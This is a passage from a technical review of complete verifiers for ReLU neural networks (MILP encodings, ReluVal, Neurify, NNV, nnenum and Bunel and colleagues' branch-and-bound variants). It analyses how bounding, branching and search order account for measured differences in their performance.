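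That makes the formal claim true only if the relaxation may contain inequalities learned in other branches. Algorithm 1 would need to store these inequalities where every call to the bounding function can read them and some calls can add more. Sharing would still be limited because, according to a comment in SCIP's source code, a conflict found through a constraint valid only in part of the tree yields a clause valid only in that part.

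Mexi and colleagues extend this by rounding and combining inequalities at each stage of the analysis. Their first version handled only programs in which every variable is 0 or 1. Network encodings also contain continuous variables, and Mexi and colleagues show that a naive extension to such mixed programs fails. Their corrected method works as long as the solver never branches on a continuous variable, so the solver cannot split the input region. With this method, SCIP solved more problems from a general collection of MILPs, with shorter running times and smaller trees.

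How much these techniques help varies. In Achterberg's experiments on feasible MILPs, conflict analysis halved the number of nodes but increased solving time by 15%. On infeasible MILPs from chip verification, it cut nodes by 90% and time by 60%. A true network property also gives an infeasible MILP when verification is posed as a feasibility question, so conflict analysis might help similarly there, but chips and neural networks have very different constraints.

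Neither Tjeng and colleagues nor Bunel and colleagues report runs with Gurobi's cuts or conflict analysis switched off. The closest evidence is a comparison of whole solvers. Using the same encoding of the 4,804-ReLU classifier, MIPVerify averaged 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 18.9 with the open-source solver Cbc and 35.8 with GLPK, which also timed out on almost 4% of the images. The choice of solver therefore matters, but the tenfold difference between Gurobi and GLPK could come from cuts, branching, heuristics or simply faster linear programming.

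### MILP verification in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says that leading verifiers no longer rely on giving a solver one compact MILP, and it describes the top tools in recent verification competitions as hybrids. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) still calls the MILP encoding the root of many verification algorithms, and derives the Planet relaxation from it by relaxing and eliminating δ.

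Researchers still use the full MILP when a trained network is part of a larger optimisation problem. The network may replace a slow simulation or a constraint that nobody can write down, and the user wants the best decision, not just a yes or no. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), for example, embeds networks as learned constraints. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) says that big-M is still the most widely used formulation for ReLU networks, and that the 0/1 variables and the size of the constants strongly affect solving time. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) likewise says that tractability depends on the limits for each ReLU.

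*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses the encoding to study training, including how far poisoned data could change a network. The weights are then variables too, so each weighted sum contains products of two variables and the constraints become quadratic. Relaxing δ alone therefore no longer produces a linear program.

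## Do interval and set-based reachability verifiers fit?

ReluVal, Neurify, NNV and nnenum all push a whole set of inputs through the network. ReluVal and Neurify track bounds on the possible outputs, while NNV and nnenum can track the exact set. All four do their own splitting instead of leaving it to a SAT or MILP solver, so their search is easy to compare with Algorithm 1. ReluVal and Neurify match it closely. Exact reachability matches it less closely, because it branches without bounding the output until the end.

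### ReluVal: intervals whose ends are equations

Plain interval arithmetic introduces error because it bounds each neuron separately. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals to reduce this error. A symbolic interval gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in the network's inputs, and ReluVal substitutes numbers for the inputs only when necessary.

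Their example is a small network that gives steering advice from the distance d to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its approach angle t, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2d + 3t, another computes d + t, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals put the two neurons in [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output is in [0, 22]. Symbolic intervals keep the expressions, and subtracting them gives d + 2t, which lies in [6, 16]. If the property is that the output never exceeds 20, only the symbolic intervals prove it without splitting.

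This works because both hidden neurons are always positive. The output of an unstable ReLU is not a linear function of the inputs, so ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0. It also replaces the upper expression with its largest value, unless that expression can never be negative. These constants can't cancel against other terms in later layers.

In the toy network, both ReLUs are unstable from the start, so ReluVal drops both of their expressions. The lower bound on y is then −8, the same as with plain intervals, and ReluVal has to bisect the input box.

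To decide which input to cut, ReluVal estimates how strongly each one influences the output. It runs backwards through the network and bounds the gradient, using a slope between 0 and 1 for every unstable ReLU. For x1, the path through a contributes between −1 and 0 and the path through b between 0 and 1, so the gradient lies between −1 and 1. The same holds for x2. ReluVal multiplies the largest absolute gradient by the width of the input's range, which gives both inputs a score of 4. (The paper's pseudocode uses only the upper end of the gradient, which would give a low score to an input that strongly lowers the output. The formula in its text uses the absolute value.)

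Suppose ReluVal cuts x1. In each half, x1 then scores 2 and x2 still scores 4, so ReluVal cuts x2 next. The earlier run of Algorithm 1 with plain intervals made the same cuts, and the bound again rises to −6 and then, with four boxes, to −4.

ReluVal also searches for counterexamples, which Bunel and colleagues' description omits. By default, it runs the network on the midpoint of each box that it cannot prove safe. It also has a shortcut for inputs that can only raise or only lower the output as they increase. In the box where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 2, the gradient is −1 for each, so the smallest output must be at (2, 2), and ReluVal needs to check only the ends of each range. This shortcut yields a valid bound from the network and the box alone, so Algorithm 1 can use it, although it is not a relaxation in the usual sense.

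### What bisection can and cannot settle

Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero as the boxes shrink. If every input's range is cut into N equal pieces, the error is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the original width and L limits how fast the computed output range grows with the input range. This takes N^d boxes for d inputs. (The formula printed in the paper joins only N boxes, which lie along a diagonal and don't cover the region.) Five inputs with N = 10 need 100,000 boxes, and an image of 784 pixels needs 2^784 even with N = 2. ReluVal avoids many of these cuts by choosing where to bisect, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

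Bisection may also never settle a property that holds with no margin. In the toy network, a − b always equals x1 + x2, so the property a − b ≥ x1 + x2 is true. However often ReluVal bisects, the line x1 + x2 = 0 passes through the interior of some box. Both ReLUs are unstable in that box, and the lower bound on a − b − x1 − x2 stays below 0. ReluVal would reach its iteration limit and report a timeout, whereas splitting on the phases of a and b would finish after at most four cases. The tolerance in the minimising form of Algorithm 1 covers this situation.

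Wang and colleagues' ablations support the explanatory claim. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by up to 49% compared with plain intervals, and the running time by 99.99%. Choosing inputs to bisect by their influence, instead of in a fixed order, cut the average depth by only 11% but the running time by up to 96%. The number of boxes can double with each level, so a small reduction in depth can save a lot of work.

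They report an average speedup of 200 times over Reluplex on ACAS Xu, with large differences between properties:

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 443,560 s (stopped) | 14,603 s |
| 2 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s |
| 6 | 220,331 s | 47 s |
| 10 | 23,683 s | 11 s |

ReluVal could check its boxes in parallel on a multi-core server, which accounts for some of the gap. It is also well suited to the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by 1, and 721 when each could change by 2. The share fell quickly towards zero as larger changes were allowed.

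### Neurify: keeping a line through each ReLU

The same group's next verifier, Neurify, avoids throwing away the expression at an unstable ReLU. As Wang, Pei and colleagues explain in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), it bounds the output with two parallel lines. For a ReLU with input s between l < 0 and u > 0, they are:

us/(u − l) ≤ a ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is also the upper edge of Planet's triangle. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. In deeper layers, the input s has separate lower and upper expressions, and Neurify computes each line from the limits of the corresponding expression.

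The strip between the lines has exactly twice the area of the triangle and includes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. In the toy network, it allows a = −2 at s = −4. In exchange, Neurify can propagate its bounds by adding and scaling expressions, without solving a linear program.

The two lines give a ≤ s/2 + 2 and b ≤ −s/2 + 2. Adding them cancels s and leaves a + b ≤ 4, so y is at least −4 and the property holds at the root. ReluVal couldn't cancel s because it had replaced both upper expressions with the number 4.

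### Does Neurify use linear programming instead?

According to Wang and colleagues, Neurify first computes symbolic interval bounds and then gives them to an LP solver. Bunel and colleagues, however, write that it calls the solver "instead of computing symbolic interval bounds".

When the bounds at the root fail to prove a property, Neurify selects an unstable ReLU and splits it into its two phases. For each phase, it gives a linear program solver the input limits, the sign of the chosen ReLU's input, and the condition that the symbolic bounds still allow a violation. If neither linear program has a solution, the property holds. These constraints are all linear in the network's inputs, so a linear program for an ACAS Xu network needs only five variables, while Planet's linear programs also have variables for the neurons.

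The solver is there because a phase split usually cuts the input box at an angle. Suppose Neurify makes a active in the toy network and keeps the old upper line for b, which is b ≤ 2 − s/2. Inserting the limits of the whole box would allow b = 4, at s = −4. The solver also has the constraint s ≥ 0, so it finds a maximum of 2. (The true value of b in this half is 0, which Neurify could reach by fixing b's phase too.)

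"Instead of" should therefore read "on top of". Neurify is still branch-and-bound with a two-stage relaxation, but the correction matters when using the framework to explain Neurify's speed. The symbolic pass does most of the approximation, leaving a small linear program.

Neurify chooses which ReLU to split using the gradient of the output with respect to the ReLU's input, an idea taken from ReluVal. If the solver finds a solution in either half, Neurify runs the real network on that input. The search ends if the violation is real, and otherwise Neurify splits again. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a depth-first search tree, so it has a search order, even though Bunel and colleagues say that it simply enumerates subproblems.

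### How much Neurify gained

On the ACAS Xu networks, Neurify was faster than ReluVal on 14 of 15 properties, with speedups ranging from 0.8 to 45 times and a median of about 10. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues say Neurify is 5,000 times faster than Reluplex "on average", and later they say "up to" 5,000 times, but their table matches neither claim. The speedup for property 6 is 148,872 times, and the median is about 1,100. Several of the ratios are understated because Reluplex ran out of time.

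An experiment that changes ReluVal in steps on three digit classifiers is more useful for the explanatory claim. Replacing its bounds with Neurify's linear bounds, while still bisecting inputs, let it settle 15% more cases on average. Switching from input bisection to phase splits let it settle up to 65% more. The first step changes only the bounding, but the second also introduces the LP solver, so its gain can't be attributed to branching alone.

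They also measured what refinement adds to the symbolic bounds, using a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and 100 images. When each pixel could change by up to 5, the symbolic bounds alone left 58 images undecided, and refinement reduced this to 12. With changes of up to 25, refinement reduced the number from 100 to 45.

The largest network in these 2018 tests was a self-driving-car model with 10,276 ReLUs and 30,000 inputs. With a limit of one hour per query, Neurify proved the property in 80 of 220 queries, refuted it in 82 and timed out on 58. Splitting the ranges of 30,000 inputs would have been infeasible, which is the main practical argument for splitting on ReLU phases.

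### Exact sets instead of bounds

NNV's exact mode uses no approximation. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues represent sets of values as star sets. A star set contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding a combination of basis vectors whose coefficients satisfy given linear constraints. The coefficients can be the network's inputs, constrained to the input region. ReluVal uses a closely related representation. Liu and colleagues note that its lower and upper expressions each correspond to a star set.

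Star sets suit ReLU networks because both operations the networks require take little computation. Applying a layer's weighted sums changes the centre and the vectors but not the constraints, and cutting the set along a ReLU's boundary adds only one constraint. If a set is instead described directly by its faces, applying the weighted sums takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, process one neuron at a time. If its input is never negative on the current set, the set stays as it is. If the input is never positive, that coordinate becomes 0. If both signs occur, the algorithm cuts the set in two and sets the coordinate to 0 in the negative half. On the toy network this gives:

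1. The weighted sums turn the input box into the line segment of all pairs (s, −s), with s between −4 and 4.
2. The input of a takes both signs, so the algorithm cuts the segment at s = 0. The half with s ≥ 0 stays as (s, −s), and the other becomes (0, −s).
3. The input of b is never positive in the first half, which becomes (s, 0). It is never negative in the second half, which stays as it is.
4. The output is −s on the first piece and s on the second. Both give the range from −4 to 0.

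The exact output set is [−4, 0], so y > −5 holds. (The pseudocode by Tran and colleagues finds the range of every neuron in a layer before making any cut there. It would cut both halves again at b, which adds an empty piece and one that covers only the line x1 + x2 = 0.)

### Branching without bounding

Each cut fixes one ReLU's phase, so the run forms the same kind of tree as a search that splits on phases. The order of the neurons is fixed, from the first layer to the last, so there is no branching rule to tune. The sign checks discard phases that cannot occur, but they consider only the layers processed so far, which amounts to a relaxation that leaves out the rest of the network. At the end of each path, a linear program checks whether the exact output set contains a violation.

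Algorithm 1 can replay such a run if its bounding function returns minus infinity until every phase is known, and the exact minimum after that. The formal claim therefore holds, but bounding contributes almost nothing to the search, because if the network is safe, the algorithm must follow every path to the end, however far the outputs are from violating the property.

Tran and colleagues show that N neurons can produce up to 2^N output stars but in practice usually produce far fewer. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports that, for ACAS Xu property 2 on eleven networks, the exact output set had between 39,810 and 471,882 pieces, a tiny fraction of the possible phase patterns. NNV's exact method finished on the eight networks with the fewest pieces and gave no result for the other three.

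An exact verifier can follow the paths in any order. Tran and colleagues process all the sets in one layer before moving to the next, which is close to breadth-first search and makes it easy to handle many sets in parallel. Bak and colleagues keep a waiting list and can always continue with the set that has advanced furthest, which is depth-first search. With a limit of ten minutes per query, breadth-first search solved about 90 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and depth-first search solved about 120.

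The extra solved queries came mainly from false properties, because depth-first search often reaches a violation before it has explored most paths. On true properties the two orders took similar times, as expected from the yes-or-no form of Algorithm 1.

After further optimisations, Bak and colleagues solved all 180 queries in under ten minutes each on a laptop, and their verifier was more than 100 times faster than NNV. They designed these optimisations to explore the same paths through the tree, so a large part of the speedup came from processing each set more quickly. This counts against a strong version of the explanatory claim, although some of the savings may come from the sign checks, which one could classify as bounding. For instance, some of the optimisations use zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients each vary independently between −1 and 1, so a verifier can find a neuron's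 range by adding up numbers, without a linear program.

### What the branch-and-bound reading leaves out

Algorithm 1 returns a minimum or a verdict, whereas exact reachability returns the set of all possible outputs. From [−4, 0] we can see that y > −5 and y ≤ 0 are true and that y > −3 is false. A branch-and-bound verifier would need a separate run for each question, and its proof of y > −5 doesn't establish whether y ≤ 0.

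NNV is organised around this difference. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, part of NNV's documentation, tells users to compute the output stars first and then intersect them with the unsafe region. The same stars can therefore be used to check any number of properties of the same network over the same input region. Computing the stars takes a lot of computation, but checking another property takes only one linear program per star.

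Each star also stays linked to the inputs that produced it, so NNV can recover every counterexample. For the false property y > −3, the counterexamples in the first piece satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 3, and those in the second satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ −3. These constraints describe two triangular corners of the input box, where every point violates the property. ReluVal can also map unsafe regions if a user asks it to continue after the first counterexample, but it uses many small boxes. For one ACAS Xu property, Wang and colleagues report 262,144 boxes, of which ReluVal proved 163,915 safe.

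This generality can lead to unnecessary splitting. For example, plain interval arithmetic proves y > −9 at the root, because its lower bound is −8, but exact reachability still cuts the set in two. It discards a phase only when no input in the region can produce it, so its tree is the same for every property that holds. Branch-and-bound verifiers can stop splitting wherever the property is already certain, so their trees can be much smaller for easy properties.

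### How the set-based tools took up bounding

Set-based verifiers soon added approximations. In its approximate mode, NNV keeps a single star for each layer. At an unstable ReLU, it adds a variable for the output and constrains it with the three inequalities of Planet's triangle, instead of cutting the star. It therefore proves y > −5 on the toy network without any cut, as Planet does. If the approximate set touches the unsafe region, NNV returns "unknown".

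In terms of Algorithm 1, this mode computes one bound at the root and stops. On ACAS Xu, Tran and colleagues found it 118 times faster than Reluplex on average, without parallel computing. Their exact method was 19 times faster than Reluplex on a multi-core machine. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) reduced the number of linear programs that both modes solve, and *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) extended both to image networks.

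nnenum, the verifier that grew out of Bak and colleagues' path enumeration, combines approximation with exact splitting. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it uses several levels of abstraction but remains complete. An approximation that already excludes the unsafe outputs makes further cuts of that set unnecessary, so pruning depends on the property again. With this change a star-set verifier becomes ordinary branch-and-bound, at the cost of the complete output set.

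The team's 2024 entry moved further in that direction. It added a form of bound propagation similar to CROWN, the method behind β-CROWN, to the zonotopes it already used, and it let users replace GLPK with Gurobi. nnenum ran on ten of the competition's benchmarks, from ACAS Xu to the image classifier VGGNet-16. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) had listed NNV, nnenum, Neurify and ReluVal among the 18 planned participants in the first competition.

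*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses NNV to compute reachable sets. It describes the exact method as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks, and lists two less precise options, the approximate star and the "relaxed star". The relaxed star has a parameter that sets how much looser it may be than the approximate star, and at 0 the two are the same.

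## How much of the measured difference do bounding, branching and search order explain?

Most comparisons of verifiers test whole programs, so they can't show which part caused a difference in results. To address this, Bunel and colleagues wrote five branch-and-bound verifiers that follow Algorithm 1 and differ in only a few parts, and compared them with Reluplex, Planet and a MILP verifier.

### Five verifiers from interchangeable parts

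| Verifier | What it splits | How it chooses | ReLU limits in each subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | Input region | Longest side | All recomputed by linear programming |
| BaBSB | Input region | Estimated gain in the lower bound | All recomputed by linear programming |
| reluBaB | ReLU phases | First unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one | All recomputed by linear programming |
| BaBSR | ReLU phases | Estimated gain in the lower bound | Fast, looser methods |
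| BaBSRL | ReLU phases | Same as BaBSR | Linear programming for one layer, fast methods for the rest |

All five compute a subproblem's lower bound by solving Planet's triangle relaxation with Gurobi, and take the subproblem with the smallest lower bound next. The study therefore varies branching and bounding but not search order.

BaBSB considers cutting each input range in half and estimates a lower bound for both halves. It then chooses the cut for which the lower of the two estimates is highest. The estimates come from a fast bounding method by Wong and Kolter, which needs little more than a backward pass through the network. Each choice takes two estimates per input, so 10 for an ACAS Xu network but 1,568 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

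BaBSR instead gives each unstable ReLU a score. The main term is the largest error of the ReLU's triangle, −ul/(u − l), multiplied by how strongly raising that ReLU's output lowers the network's output. A smaller term accounts for the constants added in each layer. One backward pass gives the scores of all ReLUs. In the toy network, a and b both score 2. The ReLU c from the Planet example scores 0 because it has no effect on y, so BaBSR would avoid splitting on it from the start, whereas MiniSat's activity scores can help avoid it only after a conflict.

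Bunel and colleagues ran the published C++ versions of Reluplex and Planet, which solve linear programs with GLPK. Their MILP verifier, MIPplanet, gives Gurobi the big-M encoding with bounds from Planet's relaxation. Each run used one processor core and had a two-hour limit unless stated otherwise.

### Which input to cut

Reluplex, the best existing method, solved 149 of 188 ACAS Xu properties (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) in one hour, and reached 149 in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

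BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they choose the input to cut, and this difference accounts for a large part of BaBSB's lead. Bunel and colleagues counted subproblems on 20 of the properties and found that BaBSB needed about a tenth as many as BaB. The two verifiers spend similar time on each subproblem, so fewer subproblems mean shorter runs. For networks with five inputs, this is good evidence for the explanatory claim.

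BaB, which splits inputs, and reluBaB, which splits phases, performed about equally well. But both use crude rules to choose the next split, so this result is weak evidence of how input and phase splits would compare under good rules. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* suggests that input splitting helps mainly because it allows the fast estimates that BaBSB relies on. By 2020 Bunel and colleagues had fast estimates for phase splits as well, but they left BaBSR out of the ACAS Xu experiment because its loose bounds make little sense on networks where tight bounds are practical to compute. A version of reluBaB with BaBSR's scores would have allowed a fair comparison with BaBSB.

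### Does reluBaB against Planet isolate bounding?

reluBaB solved far more ACAS Xu properties than Planet. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to bounding, on the grounds that the two verifiers share a branching strategy and a relaxation. The difference they have in mind is that reluBaB recomputes the limits of every ReLU after each split, while Planet keeps the limits it computed at the start.

The toy network shows why recomputing the limits can matter. Suppose a verifier has cut the input region down to the box where x1 and x2 both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so s = x1 + x2 lies between −1 and 1. With the original limits of −4 and 4, the triangles give a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. These upper bounds add up to 4 for every s, so the lower bound on y stays at −4 despite the cuts. With the new limits of −1 and 1, the triangles give a ≤ (s + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − s)/2, so y is at least −1, which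 is the exact minimum in this box.

Bunel and colleagues measured the same effect on real networks. They shrank a box around the input with the lowest output and computed the lower bound with both the old triangles and rebuilt ones. Rebuilding gave much better bounds, especially on the deeper ACAS Xu networks. This test isolates bounding, but it measures the quality of the bounds, not the running time. It also shrinks the input region, whereas reluBaB and Planet split on phases, and a phase split may do little to tighten the bounds in the layers before the split ReLU.

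The running times are harder to interpret because Planet and reluBaB differ in much more than their limits:

| | Planet | reluBaB |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU limits | Computed once | Recomputed after each split |
| Choice of ReLU | MiniSat's activity scores | First unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one |
| Search order | Depth-first, with backjumps and restarts | Smallest lower bound first |
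| Learned clauses | Yes | No |
| Counterexamples | Reported only once every phase is fixed | Sought at random inputs in each subproblem |
| Linear programming | GLPK | Gurobi |
| Language | C++ | Python |

Planet and reluBaB therefore have different branching strategies, unless the term means only splitting on ReLU phases, which both do. Some of the other differences should favour Planet, such as its learned clauses and compiled code. Others favour reluBaB, and Bunel and colleagues warn that its solver, Gurobi, may be faster than Planet's, GLPK.

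The row on counterexamples probably matters a good deal. An appendix reports true and false properties separately, and Planet solved none of the false ACAS Xu properties. Part of reluBaB's lead therefore comes from properties where happening upon a counterexample can end the search. Finding one still counts as bounding in Algorithm 1, but it concerns the upper bound and doesn't involve rebuilding triangles.

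The result is reversed on Ehlers's shallow network for predicting vehicle collisions. Most solvers handled all 500 properties within about ten seconds. Planet was among the fastest, and reluBaB was much slower, probably because bounds computed once are already good enough in a shallow network and reluBaB spends its time recomputing bounds that hardly change.

A better test would keep reluBaB's bounds at their initial values and change nothing else, but Bunel and colleagues report no such run. Their comparison of MILP formulations comes closer: looser bounds alone slowed Gurobi down on ACAS Xu, so bounding does matter on these networks. How much of the gap between reluBaB and Planet it explains is still unknown.

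### Giving Planet's relaxation to other solvers

Three years earlier, Ehlers ran a simpler experiment on the collision problems. He gave them to Gurobi and to the SMT solver Yices, first in a plain encoding and then with Planet's linear approximation added. The approximation consists of the triangle inequalities and similar ones for MaxPool nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. The running times with the approximation include the time Planet took to compute it.

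In the plain encoding, Gurobi and Yices were both too slow for practical use, and Gurobi was slower than Yices. With the approximation, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most problems. Yices also improved but remained slower than Planet.

Since the solver stays the same in each pair of runs, the improvement must come from the added inequalities. This supports the explanatory claim better than the comparison of reluBaB with Planet does. It also shows that a solver with Planet's relaxation can do without Planet's search on these problems. We can't conclude that Planet's clauses and implied phases were useless, because Gurobi's faster linear programming may have made up for their absence. Ehlers mentions that Planet spends most of its time on linear programs. Gurobi didn't answer his hardest digit query, the one with a required margin of 35, within four hours either, even with the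 approximation.

The developers of Reluplex had also compared their verifier with Gurobi and four SMT solvers. They took two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output can reach a given value, with a limit of four hours per query:

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 s |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s |
| Yices | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
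| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Gurobi's logs show that it quickly solved every query that needed no case split and timed out on all the others.

The encoding put Gurobi at a disadvantage in this comparison. It used one very large constant M for all ReLUs, which makes the relaxation far looser than the triangle relaxation, and presolve apparently did not tighten it enough. The comparison therefore shows how Gurobi performs with a poor relaxation, and doesn't establish that Reluplex's search is better. All eight queries also had a solution, so they tested how fast each solver finds one and not how fast it proves that none exists.

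However, better bounds didn't put MILP ahead on ACAS Xu. In Bunel and colleagues' tests, MIPplanet took its bounds from Planet's relaxation but still solved fewer properties than Reluplex, even though Reluplex used the slower linear programming library.

### Many quick subproblems or a few slow ones

Bunel and colleagues also measured the average time each verifier spends on a subproblem. Dividing two hours by these times gives a rough idea of how large a tree each verifier can afford:

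| Verifier | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s | 424,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| BaB | 2.11 s | 3,400 |

reluBaB spends about 1,100 times as long on a subproblem as Planet, so it finishes first only if its tree is more than 1,100 times smaller. On ACAS Xu, it often was.

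Most of the extra time probably goes into bounding rather than running Python. Recomputing the lower and upper bounds of all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network takes up to 600 linear programs. If reluBaB solved all 600 in its 1.69 seconds, each took about 3 milliseconds, which is not much longer than Planet needs for a whole subproblem.

The figures are only roughly comparable across programs. A subproblem in Reluplex can involve many repairs and pivots, while Planet can skip the linear program if its cache already contains the answer. The comparison is more reliable among reluBaB, BaB and BaBSB, which share a design.

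The best balance between fast and thorough bounding depends on how quickly the time per subproblem grows with the size of the network, compared with how quickly tighter bounds shrink the search tree. Slow, thorough bounding worked well on ACAS Xu, but it no longer did when Bunel and colleagues tested image classifiers.

### Convolutional networks

The experiments used two convolutional digit classifiers trained to be robust, one with 4,804 ReLUs and one with 1,226. They tested 1,000 robustness properties on the larger network and 1,200 on the smaller one, with a time limit of one hour.

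Before the main experiment, Bunel and colleagues screened the verifiers on properties easy enough for MIPplanet to solve within 100 seconds. Under the same time limit, Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify timed out on all of them. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet. Only BaBSR and ERAN performed comparably to MIPplanet.

The reluBaB method failed here because its thorough bounding was too slow. A linear program on the small network took about 0.17 seconds. Solving two for each of the 1,226 ReLUs would take up to seven minutes, so reluBaB may not have finished bounding a single subproblem before its time ran out. Bunel and colleagues credit the same thorough bounding for reluBaB's success on ACAS Xu. They conclude that with limited computing power, a good branching strategy may help more than a tighter relaxation.

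They attribute BaBSR's success over Planet and Reluplex to how it chooses ReLUs and its ability to stop early at a counterexample. That may well be right, but the comparison has the same weakness as before, because BaBSR also uses a different linear programming library, search order and set of limits. They report no BaBSR run with ReLUs chosen at random, which would have shown how much its scores for choosing them contribute.

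The comparison of BaBSR with MIPplanet is better controlled because Bunel and colleagues gave both verifiers the same initial bounds for the ReLUs. Both therefore start from the same relaxation, but BaBSR then splits according to its scores, while MIPplanet leaves the rest of the search to Gurobi.

On the small network, BaBSR was much faster than MIPplanet on easy properties. Its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest, mainly on true properties. On the large network, BaBSR performed better throughout, especially on false properties.

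Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. On the large network a linear program takes several seconds, so at least ten times fewer splits fit into an hour, and the search would end before the scores deteriorate. The results would look much the same if Gurobi improved during the search while BaBSR did not. Gurobi can use the results of earlier splits to choose which variables to split on, and it can reuse cuts and conflicts, all of which should help more in a large tree. Telling these explanations apart would require runs with the relevant Gurobi features switched off.

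ERAN also solves a MILP in its complete mode, but it computes the bounds differently. It did worse than BaBSR and MIPplanet on the small network but beat MIPplanet on the large one. Bunel and colleagues think its bounds may be tighter on the large network. If so, which bounding method works better depends on network size, even between two verifiers that both leave the search to a MILP solver.

### Two copies of the same network

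Bunel and colleagues built another set of problems, TwinStream, to study neurons that behave alike. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network with random weights. Both copies read the same inputs, and the full network outputs the difference between their results, plus a positive constant. The two results cancel, so the output always equals the constant, and the property that the output is positive holds.

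If p and q both equal ReLU(s), with s between −4 and 4, then the output p − q + 1 is always 1. But the triangle relaxation bounds p and q separately, so at s = 0 it allows p = 0 and q = 2, which gives −1. A verifier using this relaxation has to split to prove that the output is positive.

MIPplanet did best on the 81 problems. BaB and BaBSB, which split the input region, did worst. Among the verifiers that split on ReLU phases, reluBaB, which had the tightest bounds, and BaBSR, which had the most elaborate method for choosing ReLUs, were the weakest. Reluplex reported counterexamples for several properties that have none.

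Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSR's failure to how it scores ReLUs. The score assumes that fixing one ReLU leaves the others unchanged, but when neurons are strongly correlated, fixing one also changes the bounds on its neighbours. reluBaB accounts for these effects but spends too long on each subproblem. BaBSRL, which uses linear programming for only one layer, beat both. Since BaBSRL differs from BaBSR mainly in these bounds, its better results show again that better bounding can help when it isn't too slow.

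The paper doesn't explain why MIPplanet wins. Gurobi's presolve may benefit from the many duplicate equations, or its cuts may link the two copies. In either case, the description "MILP with a triangle relaxation" leaves out too much to predict the result. The networks are also artificial, and Bunel and colleagues caution that random weights may not represent real uses.

### Changing only the search order

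All five of their verifiers use the same search order, so comparing them can't show how much search order matters. The clearest measurement so far is Bak and colleagues' comparison of depth-first and breadth-first search, in which the order mattered mainly for false properties.

Two methods from 2025 change only the search order of branch-and-bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* introduces Oliva, which ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample and explores the most likely first. If there is no counterexample, Oliva visits the same subproblems in a different order, so its developers expect it to be not much slower than ordinary branch-and-bound. That expectation is consistent with the yes-or-no form of Algorithm 1.

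The Oliva paper describes the usual order as "first come, first served". That is a weaker baseline than the order used by the 2020 verifiers, which already took the subproblem with the smallest lower bound first. A low bound is a rough sign that a subproblem may contain a counterexample, so an improvement over first come, first served might not carry over to those verifiers.

ABONN, from *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), uses Monte Carlo tree search. It updates its estimate of which branches are promising as it searches, and returns to neglected branches if it finds no counterexample. The paper compares ABONN with leading verifiers on 552 problems. Comparisons with other complete verifiers can show whether ABONN is useful, but isolating the effect of its search order requires a comparison that uses the same bounding and splitting.

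### No single best verifier

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared whole verifiers on the robustness of image classifiers. They found no single best verifier among those that run on CPUs or among those that use GPUs. Which one performs well depends on the network, the data set and the size of the permitted change to the input. Their GPU comparisons include β-CROWN against MN-BaB on handwritten digits and β-CROWN against BaDNB on small colour images. All three are branch-and-bound verifiers even in the narrow sense, so being one does not determine how a verifier performs on a given problem.

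These comparisons don't show whether bounding, branching or search order is responsible for the difference, since the tools differ in many ways. They are evidence against any fixed ranking of relaxations or branching rules. König and colleagues see major potential in choosing a verifier for each problem, or in running several in parallel and taking the first answer.

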